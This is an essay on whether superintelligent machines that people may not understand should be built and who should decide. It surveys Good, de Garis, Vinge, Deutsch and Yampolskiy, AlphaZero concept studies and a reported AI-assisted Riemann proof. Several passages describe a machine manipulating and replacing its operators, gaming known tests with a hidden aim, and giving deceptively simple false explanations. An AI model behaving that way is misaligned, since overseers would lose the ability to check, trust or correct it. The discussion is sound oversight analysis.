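# Whether to build superintelligent machines that humans may not understand, and who should decide

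## The question and where it came from

A superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all domains. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated one, but some of the companies that train the most capable AI models expect to have one soon. The head of Meta's Superintelligence Labs announced in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", according to the news site Common Dreams.

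People may be unable to understand how a superintelligent machine thinks or why it acts as it does, so one question is whether to build such machines at all. The other is who should take part in that decision, and whether the few companies and governments now making it owe everyone else a say.

The questions of whether to build superintelligent machines and who should decide belong together because a single builder can settle the matter for everybody. A patient can avoid the risks of an operation by refusing it, but people who object to superintelligence cannot avoid its risks once somebody else has built it. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper, Hugo de Garis has opponents of building complain that the builders are risking the lives of people who object along with their own. Experts may be able to estimate how likely a disaster is, but that calculation cannot settle whether to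 build. Somebody must also judge how much danger is worth running for how much gain, and an engineer has no obvious advantage over a nurse in making that judgment. Who decides would matter much less if such machines turned out to be impossible or harmless.

### What counts as superintelligence

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Some catalogues date his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, to 1965 and others to 1966. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the idea its current name. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from creative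 work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community. These can do things that no single person can, but Bostrom did not count them as intellects, and they are worse than one human brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

Human-level AI falls short of this standard. A machine that did most intellectual work about as well as a competent person would upset the labour market, but people could still understand its thinking. A system that beats everyone at only one task also falls short. Chess programs have been unbeatable for years, but their skill doesn't extend to tasks such as running a government. According to Index's *Az emberiség túlélése a tét* (2023), a Hungarian report of an interview with de Garis, he described ChatGPT and similar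 systems as idiot savants, highly skilled in one area but without a broad grasp of the world. Models have improved a great deal since, but the distinction still holds because Bostrom's definition requires a wide range of abilities as well as a high level of ability.

The word "superintelligence" has recently gained a second, official meaning. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directs the US executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Nordangård's newsletter essay *Donald Trump and World Economic Forum are externalizing the Superintelligence (SI)* quotes both the order and Bostrom's later definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The order's term covers even a spam filter, while no existing system meets Bostrom's definition.

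### The intelligence explosion

Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would soon be surpassed. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that is better than people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people could. Each new machine could then design a better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

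A few years earlier, Good (1962) had imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He supposed that one could probably build the equivalent of a human baby for many times the expense, and a baby Newton or better for a small percentage more. Its makers would then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. In *Speculations* he guessed that going from a human-level machine to an ultraintelligent one would roughly double the cost. Good had no such machine to measure, so these were guesses, but the idea that the human level is not a natural stopping place has lasted. In this view, nearly all the difficulty lies in reaching that level.

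Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. His definition implies that the machine designs better than people do, but the machine might not improve on itself by as much as people improved on their earlier machines, since each step might be harder than the one before. If the first redesign adds ten points of ability, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, the total gain never passes twenty. If each redesign instead adds twice as much as the last, the gains run to ten, twenty, forty, and the total grows without limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, treats this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as an open problem about the returns on intelligence that a system reinvests in making itself more intelligent.

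Good also attached a condition to his most famous sentence. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article in Gizmodo points out that people who quote him often leave out the condition, and the collection of his sayings at organism.earth ends the sentence at "make". Good wanted the machine to obey and also to explain to its less intelligent owners how they could go on controlling it. This is an odd condition, because it assumes that they could follow the explanation and would have some reason to believe it.

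Good favored building such a machine, and *Speculations* opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on its early construction. But he also worried about the danger in his other writings. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes several of them in a timeline of early ideas about the danger. In 1959 Good held that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 he was explaining that control of the power switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted someone to found an association to consider the problem, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

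What Good asked for in 1959 is now called alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its designers or humanity intend. The people who would have to achieve it work mostly at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

### De Garis and the two camps

Muehlhauser's timeline goes back to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler called for destroying every machine before machines could supplant people. De Garis, an Australian-born researcher who later designed "artificial brains", expected many people to side with Butler, many others to oppose him, and the dispute to become the main issue in world politics.

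In *What If AI Succeeds?*, published in *AI Magazine*, De Garis (1989) forecast that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two, researchers would have learned to use that capacity in brainlike ways. He called a superintelligent machine an "artilect", from "artificial intellect". He expected the politics of the twenty-first century to then focus on who or what would be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference on the subject.

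De Garis wrote a companion essay for a philosophy journal in May 1989 that is closer to the present question. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, De Garis (1990) asked whether humanity should let anyone build artilects, and whether it should let artilects modify themselves beyond human comprehension. He compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about where splitting uranium might lead, although the bomb, unlike an artilect, had no intelligence.

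De Garis accepted that people could build intelligent machines that obey, but he did not call them artilects. He worried about a machine that could rebuild itself. He expected it to do this much as evolution does, by trying a change to some part of itself and keeping whatever worked. Any machine has some top-level structures that no higher structure evaluates. A machine that changes those has nothing left with which to assess the change, and de Garis thought it might have to fall back on survival, the test that biology uses. People could not work out what a given change would lead to, because that would take a greater intellect than theirs. So they could never be sure that the regard for humans its makers had built in would survive the next change. He thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which bind robots to protect and obey people, were useless for a machine that changes itself at random.

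The essay's argument depends heavily on changes being made "at random". It does not consider a machine that understands its own design well enough to improve it on purpose, and such a machine might also take care to keep its aims unchanged. The essay's other premise, that a lesser mind cannot foresee what a change in a greater one will do, does not depend on randomness and is harder to dismiss.

De Garis put the decision 20 to 50 years ahead and thought it unlikely that a world state strong enough to enforce a ban would exist by then. He expected military powers to say that they could not risk stopping in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots", and funding to continue until it was too late. He thought this was a strong reason to set up at least a skeleton world government within a generation, a hope he considered less naive than it sounded. He also questioned whether a ban, if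 one came about, should last for ever. He expected one party, the "Cosmists", to oppose a permanent ban because they would see it as a duty to begin the next phase of evolution. Their opponents, the "Terras", would want human beings to remain dominant on Earth and would resist at any cost. He suggested that the Cosmists could be sent to a distant planet to build their artilects there and take the consequences, but noted that the artilects might come back.

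The Terras soon became "Terrans". *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), a summary of de Garis's interview with *Wired*, used the new name in August 1997. By 2008 de Garis had added a third group, the "Cyborgs", who would rather become artilects, by adding components to their own brains, than build or forbid them.

De Garis belonged to both of the original camps. In a draft of his book *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) confessed to religious awe at the thought of building godlike creatures and terror at what might follow, and he carried on building. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he argued that work should not stop yet but that humanity should have the chance to stop the artilect if it chose to. At the end of his talks, he had the audience vote on whether to build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe out humanity. By his 2008 account,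 the result usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60, though people who attend such talks are not a representative sample of humanity.

### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts in this field have a poor record, beginning with Good's, who thought it "more probable than not" that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Bostrom argued in 1998 for the first third of the twenty-first, which has not yet ended. In 1989 de Garis named the period from 2009 to 2039, so it is too early to judge his forecast. He later chose later dates. His 2001 draft moved the danger to the second half of the century, and his 2008 paper put the war late in it. If the companies now predicting superintelligence are roughly right, his first estimate was better than his revisions. He also backed artificial neural networks, the basis of today's models, when enthusiasm for them was new. He expected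 brain science and a kind of artificial evolution to supply the designs, but they mostly have not.

He was half right about government. As he expected, there is no world state, and so no body that could enforce a worldwide ban. But the skeleton world government he hoped to see within a generation has not appeared either, and in 2008 he still expected a global government by the middle of the century. His explanation of why a ban would fail has held up in one respect. In 2001 he named the United States and China as the rivals who would not dare to stop, and Common Dreams lists the fear that China will get there first among the usual arguments against slowing down. He was wrong that defence ministries would lead the research and that it would then spread to commerce, since private companies are in front. It is too early to tell whether rivalry will defeat a ban, because members of the US Congress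 introduced a bill for one only in September 2026.

The war de Garis predicted has not happened, but the sides he described exist in a milder form. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* the computer scientist Stuart Russell mentions people who would be content to see AI replace humanity, but adds that he disagrees and "we could take a vote on that". On the other side, protesters held a March Against AI Extinction in London in November 2026. These are not armed factions, let alone the billions of dead that de Garis predicted in 2008 by extending a curve of war deaths from Napoleon onwards. He has not withdrawn the prediction. In the 2023 interview, as Index reported it, he called a halt to AI development unrealistic and said that most people would fight rather than accept second place among the species.

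When de Garis wrote, he thought the machines were two generations away, so the dilemma was not yet urgent. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and one of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. They released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No mathematician had managed it unaided, but a result in a single field does not meet Bostrom's definition. Days later Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, went much further, writing that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, which is Good's loop, and that people might lose control of the outcome. Wang runs one of the labs in the race and has reasons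 to talk up its pace. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that there was no risk of superintelligence coming and that the danger lay in the people who own the software. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with Wang's warning but noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, or that a government should make it. Fithian wanted the labs to stop training new frontier models at once, so that society could "deliberate broadly about how to proceed".

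## What it means for a machine's intelligence to be incomprehensible

People who expect not to understand a superintelligent machine may mean that they could not read its inner workings, predict its actions, understand its results, see the point of its aims, or grasp its ideas at all. The first is already true of the software that recognizes a face to unlock a phone. A machine can be incomprehensible in only one of these ways. De Garis's worry about artilects that modify themselves was mainly that people could not predict what they would do, while Good's condition for safety depends on whether people could follow a machine's explanations.

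### Five meanings

A machine has an opaque mechanism if its makers cannot understand its inner workings, even if its answers are easy to follow. Many early AI programs were not opaque. Engineers wrote down the rules that human experts used, often as a tree of yes-or-no questions, and anyone could trace a decision back through the tree. A neural network instead learns from data and stores what it has learned as a huge collection of numbers, called weights. Its makers can print out every weight and still not understand how it reaches its answers. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines a network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred facts with their weights would tell the applicant very little. A list of only the two most important would be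 readable, but it would omit the other 98, which also contributed and might have changed the decision. People are opaque in this way too, since most can recognize faces without being able to explain how.

A machine is unpredictable if people cannot tell beforehand what it will do. Unpredictability is central to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), in which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that intelligence greater than ours would bring a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought writers of careful science fiction were the first to feel this, because they kept running into things they could not know, even when they extrapolated diligently. When Vinge once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell turned the story down, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could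 write it.

The essay *Vingean uncertainty*, on the forum LessWrong, explains the reasoning using Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves. They still knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to succeed.

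A person can predict that a machine will succeed without being able to predict what it will do. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each move that the chess computer Deep Blue might make next, and a second program picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose badly. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably better than anything the spectator had thought of, while a surprising move from the random program is probably a blunder. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives an everyday example: a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict that they will arrive, even without being able to predict any of the turns.

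Predicting where a driver will end up depends on knowing what the driver wants and that the driver is competent. In chess, the rules define winning, so we already know what a player is trying to do. No such rules define the aims of a machine that can do almost anything, and if people are wrong about those aims, their confidence in its competence will make their forecast worse.

A result is unsurveyable if people can check it step by step but it is too long or complicated for a person to grasp as a whole. The idea comes from the philosophy of mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which states that any flat map can be colored with four colors so that neighboring countries differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries and had a computer work through them. They later acknowledged that the computations made their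 proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally accepted, and that some colleagues were dismayed. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this was no longer a traditional proof, because no mathematician had surveyed all of it and a well-designed computer experiment filled the gap.

Mathematicians usually want a proof to convince them that a theorem is true and also to show them why. An unsurveyable proof can convince them without showing them why. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), described a newer proof but wrote that the result was still "not yet fully understood". Calude, in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (2001), found that the original proof was still controversial a quarter of a century later. Tymoczko may have overstated how peculiar this gap is to computers, since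 a mathematician who cites a long paper has rarely checked everything in it and relies on referees and colleagues for the rest.

A machine's aims are unintelligible if people cannot see why anyone would want them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined someone who wants a saucer of mud for no purpose and not because of anything about the mud. A listener would understand the words but not what makes the mud desirable. People could still plan around that aim because it is easy to state. An aim that depended on distinctions they had no words for would leave them worse off. Unintelligible aims are worse than merely unknown ones, which give people more to reason from. *Vingean uncertainty* describes people who find a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could tell that somebody had designed it very well and that it moved energy around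 efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for.

Something is out of conceptual reach if humans could not understand it however much time, help or explanation they had. The philosopher Colin McGinn called this "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He defined a kind of mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property or theory. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so a monkey may grasp what a rat cannot, and a person what a monkey cannot. McGinn was writing about consciousness, not computers. He thought that some ordinary natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that humans will never understand that property.

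### Whether anything is out of human reach

The case for a limit on human understanding usually starts with other animals. A dog can't learn calculus, however patiently it is taught, and it doesn't know what it is missing. Human brains also evolved, so it would be remarkable if they had no such blind spots. Vinge added that speed might not help. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He evidently doubted it, though he allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result.

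The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", drawing on the fact that any general-purpose computer above a fairly low threshold can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that explanation has a threshold too, and that humans have crossed it while dogs have not. On this view dogs can't explain anything at all, so their failure with calculus doesn't tell us what people might fail at. A machine could outdo people in speed and memory, but people can make up for both with computers and other tools. Deutsch argues that insisting some explanations would still be beyond them amounts to denying that the world is explicable, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

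McGinn can answer that last charge, because on his view something might have a natural explanation that one kind of mind can grasp and another cannot. Deutsch's argument therefore depends on universality, but the universality that mathematicians have proved is about carrying out computations, not understanding them. A clerk with enough paper could work through a chess program's arithmetic by hand and arrive at its move without learning why the move was good. One could say that the clerk and the paper together understand it, but the clerk alone still would not. Deutsch's better reply is that the clerk can guess at explanations and test them, as scientists do with nature. The history of science makes that a sensible thing to try, though it doesn't guarantee success.

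Yampolskiy tries to prove that there is a limit to how well machine decisions can be explained and understood. He calls a system unexplainable if, for some of its decisions, nobody can provide an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if, for some of its decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. His main argument for unexplainability comes from data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than a copy of the whole system and its data, but must keep everything relevant. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits and only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information. Fewer than one in 500 can shrink by ten digits or more. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no accurate explanation short enough to be useful. He notes that a machine limited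 to decisions it can explain would sometimes have to pass over the best one.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not show which decisions cannot be explained more briefly. Strings that cannot be compressed look random, and an intelligent system is useful mainly because it finds patterns in data that are not random. Complete accuracy is also a very demanding standard for an explanation. Nobody can explain why a glass broke down to the last molecule, but it is still true and useful to know that it fell on a stone floor. The mortgage lender in Yampolskiy's example might be able to tell an applicant that the network would have approved the loan if their income were slightly higher. That explanation leaves out most of the hundred facts but may still be exactly true.

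Some of his other arguments are weaker. He expects people to be unable to understand a concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. But an IQ score ranks people against one another and does not measure how hard an idea they could learn. He also treats explanations as proofs and appeals to Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements about numbers cannot be proved from a given set of axioms. A machine using the same axioms could not prove them either, so the theorem does not distinguish machines from people.

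Yampolskiy's argument from memory is stronger. A simple machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot always check whether brackets match, however deeply they are nested, because at some depth it loses count, but a machine that can keep adding memory can. Yampolskiy thinks that people, who hold about seven items in short-term memory, would be similarly limited compared with a machine that holds a trillion. But he describes this as a failure in practice, and concedes that with infinite time people might belong to the same class as the machine. His disagreement with Deutsch on this point is more about whether the extra time matters than about what is possible.

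A large difference in thinking speed would matter a lot. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly. The captors would need more than 2,700 years to do the thinking the prisoner does in one day. If a machine had the same advantage over people, Deutsch could be entirely right that they would eventually understand its day's work, but they would have to decide what to do about it long before then. Eventual understanding is useful for something like a proof, which stays valid while mathematicians spend decades on it. It is of very little use to somebody who must decide this month whether to let a machine build the successor it has designed, especially if that successor will have designed another by the time anyone understands the first.

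Deutsch can fairly answer that people could use machines to help them look for shorter and clearer explanations. People have recently tried this with a proof and a chess program.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis describes where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof that Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). A person reading 40 hours a week, at ten seconds a line, would need more than 20 years to finish it.

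Lean, a program that dates from 2013, spares mathematicians much of the work of checking proofs, as Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small piece of code called the kernel uses basic axioms of logic to make sure that an argument has no gaps. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to turn up in two of them.

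Lean's kernel cannot check whether a theorem's formal statement means what its author says it means, so somebody has to read the statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already formalized the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement. A person who wants to trust the result therefore has to understand a short statement and its definitions, but can leave the 17 million lines of proof to the checkers.

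This arrangement made some kinds of incomprehensibility harmless. Claude's mechanism is opaque, but nobody needed to trust Claude, because a much simpler program that people can read checked its work. Nobody needed to predict its conduct either. Alpöge chose its aim, so that was always clear, and pointed it toward a promising approach, but he eventually could not keep up with it. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admits to a limited mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof.

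The result established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it was so hard to survey that almost nobody learned why. This is a loss for mathematicians, who had hoped to understand the reasons as well. In International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile expected that a proof that was both correct and understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

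But the length of the first version was a poor guide to how difficult the ideas were. A version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth as long, appeared on November 25. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, confirmed it with computer checks, as he had the original, and reported this in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At ten seconds a line, a reader could finish the short version in a little over five weeks. Like the clerk with the chess program, that reader might well reach the end without seeing why the theorem is true, but specialists can now at least divide up the pages.

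As of early December, no human fully understood the proof, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed. Alpöge had named some of the main ingredients, including theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. He credited Claude with deciding how many to chain together. According to Techno-Science, he did not yet understand all the arguments, and researchers were trying to turn the code into explanations that specialists could follow.

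Two weeks is too short to draw any conclusion from that. Experts took about three years to satisfy themselves that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was correct, though it was one person's work and ran to fewer than a hundred pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, makes every claimant wait at least two years after publication, and its president, Martin Bridson, expects understanding to take time. Nothing so far suggests that the ideas are beyond human understanding. If specialists still don't understand them after ten years with the short version and Claude's help, that will begin to look like evidence that they can't.

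### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still recovered many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have, then tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world.

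Researchers first looked for signs that AlphaZero used concepts missing from human play. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and measured how many independent directions each set spanned in its internal representation. This is a rough proxy for the number of concepts used. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The raw positions spanned almost the same number (728 and 730), so the extra variety came from how the network represented them.

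To find a concept, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. They looked for another list, v, for which v·z was at least as large at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the rejected lines. Many lists might pass, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which forces most entries to zero. This v represents something the preferred line had more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

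The researchers next tested whether one player could pass each candidate concept to another. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move less than a fifth of the time on positions involving the concept, trained it on examples, and tested it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not account for them consistently better than human games did.

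*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the students as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first attempted puzzles on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

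| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which looks too small. Gains and losses of the sizes they report imply an error of at least 0.3 across 13 concepts, so the improvement is less certain than the published error suggests.

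One concept illustrates what the players were learning. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour works because the advanced pawn leaves the black king slightly exposed. Several moves later, this makes it good for White to give up the queen, which would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the calculations, and improved from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

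Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, and it has obvious limits. It had four participants and no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions. The players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers raise this possibility themselves, but doubt that players this strong need the reminder. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The search covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network, and the players had a fixed amount of time.

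How the researchers selected concepts matters most for the dispute about human limits. The 2023 version said that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but the researchers had deliberately kept only concepts they could teach to another program. Many of the discarded concepts were probably familiar, or useful in only a single position. Some may have been too hard to teach, but the study cannot show how many. The study does show that a machine can develop concepts that are new to the best human players, and that those players can grasp some of them.

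It is less clear that the players understood the ideas in Deutsch's sense. The researchers found the concepts hard to put into words and warned that their descriptions might miss part of them. Go players seem to be in a similar position. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* quotes a player who has learned from AI less by reasoning through each move than by developing an intuition. In the same article, Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that the top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the machines' moves. Both accounts come from excerpts that a reader posted on the chess forum TalkChess, so they are thin evidence, but they fit the chess study, in which the grandmasters could find more of AlphaZero's moves afterward although no one could state the rule.

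The mechanism of the chess program AlphaZero is opaque, though researchers can now read parts of it. The program is otherwise not very mysterious. Its individual moves surprise even grandmasters, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. Its games are short enough to play through on a board. Its aim is to win, although people can misread how it goes about that. Human players who are ahead usually simplify the position and try to finish quickly, because they get tired and make mistakes. AlphaZero often maneuvers slowly instead, which can look strange, but nothing in its training rewarded it for winning sooner.

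### Which kinds already exist

Opaque mechanisms are now normal because the most capable AI models are all neural networks. Chess programs have made moves that their programmers could not predict since at least Deep Blue. Proofs too long for a person to check by hand have existed since 1976. The Riemann proof shows that AI can now produce them on an enormous scale, and that people can sometimes shorten them within days.

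The idea that machines could have aims humans cannot understand is still a conjecture. AlphaZero's tendency to win slowly has an ordinary explanation, and Claude was working on a problem that mathematicians had long wanted to solve. But researchers who cannot understand a system's internal workings have to infer its aims from its behavior, so they could miss an aim that made no sense to them or mistake it for a malfunction.

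No machine is known to have produced an idea beyond human conceptual reach. But chess and number theory are favorable places to look for understanding, because both have exact rules and chess players and mathematicians can take as long as they like. A superintelligence would also make plans about economies and wars, and nobody can check those by computer before carrying them out. AlphaZero, which is superhuman at a few board games, is also not much of a guide to what Vinge meant by strong superhumanity.

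An idea of that kind would also be hard to recognize. When people fail to follow an explanation, they cannot tell from the failure alone whether the idea is beyond them or the explanation was bad. Yampolskiy expects that an advanced AI could also give people a false explanation simple enough to make them believe they had understood, much as adults satisfy small children by telling them that a stork brings babies.

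## Whether incomprehensibility is a reason not to build

People rely every day on things they do not understand, so the fact that nobody could understand a superintelligence would not by itself show that nobody should build one. An argument against building has to explain why the lack of understanding would be dangerous. Its premises run as follows:

1. A superintelligence would be incomprehensible to people in a way that matters.
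2. People cannot check what they cannot understand.
3. People cannot safely trust or correct what they cannot check.
4. People should not give great power to something they cannot safely trust or correct, or put it in a position to take such power.
5. Building a superintelligence risks exactly that.

If all five are true, people have a reason not to build a superintelligence. That reason would no longer hold if someone found a way to do the checking, so it supports waiting more strongly than it supports a permanent ban. Large enough benefits could also outweigh it.

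### Which incomprehensibility matters

The first premise requires only that people will not know the machine's goal, or what its plan would do, when they have to decide whether to let it act. An opaque mechanism is not enough to establish this. Claude is opaque, but mathematicians could rely on its proof of the Riemann hypothesis because a separate program had checked it. The premise also doesn't require ideas that humans could never understand, which nobody has shown to exist.

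In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper on whether political theory could accept a superintelligent authority, Rost (2026) uses a stricter definition of incomprehensibility. Rost treats opacity as a problem that engineers might fix, and calls a machine incomprehensible only if its reasoning is beyond people's conceptual reach. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because a machine that owes its advantage to mental operations people cannot perform would lose that advantage if it had to reason in ways they could follow.

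This seems too quick. A machine might owe its advantage to speed and memory, as Deutsch would expect, and then it could reason in steps people can follow and still be far ahead of them. Rost concedes that the verdict on such a machine would change considerably if opacity were the whole problem. But until engineers solve the problem of opacity, an opaque machine is as hard to oversee as an incomprehensible one. The first premise is fairly safe if it claims only that people won't understand a superintelligence when they need to unless somebody first does a lot of work to make it understandable.

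### Checking and finding

The second premise is false as it stands. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 may try dividing by 23 different primes before reaching 89. Anyone given the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing how it was found. Solutions to Sudoku puzzles and school timetables are also easier to check than to find. Most computer scientists believe that some problems with quickly checkable answers can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. This open question is known as P versus NP.

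A less able person can therefore sometimes check the work of a more able one. The checker needs an exact definition of success, and a test that is short enough to carry out and doesn't depend on the other party's word. The Riemann proof met both conditions. A claim that a certain chess move wins meets only the first. Winning is clearly defined, but confirming the claim requires considering every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on, which can take as much skill as finding the move.

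"This plan is good for people" meets neither condition. People disagree about what is good for them, and any exact stand-in leaves something out. For example, a plan that banned all vehicles, including ambulances, would pass a test that counted only road deaths. The result would also arrive late, since people would find out whether a plan for the economy was good by living under it, perhaps when they could no longer reverse it. A computer could confirm every calculation in the plan without resolving either difficulty. Engineers already separate defining a system's purpose from assessing whether the system works as specified, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on research priorities in AI safety, has a heading for each.

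In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the LessWrong user frmsaul (2026) concludes that people can hand a task with an easily verified score even to an AI they do not trust, because anyone can see how well it did. People still have to decide which scores are worth raising. Governments don't always have an easily verified score to rely on. According to ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest*, the prime minister of Sweden asks AI models for second opinions on policy, and the German chancellor tries them on draft laws. But nobody has evidence on whether to believe a model about, say, how long a foreign regime will last.

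People could ask for less than a proof that a plan is good. Engineers check that a bridge will carry a given load without showing that it is the best possible bridge, and a government can try a policy in one town first. Checks like these would catch many honest mistakes. They would be less useful against a machine that had some other aim and knew the tests, because it could design a plan that passed them all. So the second premise needs rewording: people cannot check what they do not understand unless they can say exactly what they want and test for it independently. Most of the decisions that would make a superintelligence powerful do not meet that condition.

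### How well people and models judge safety research

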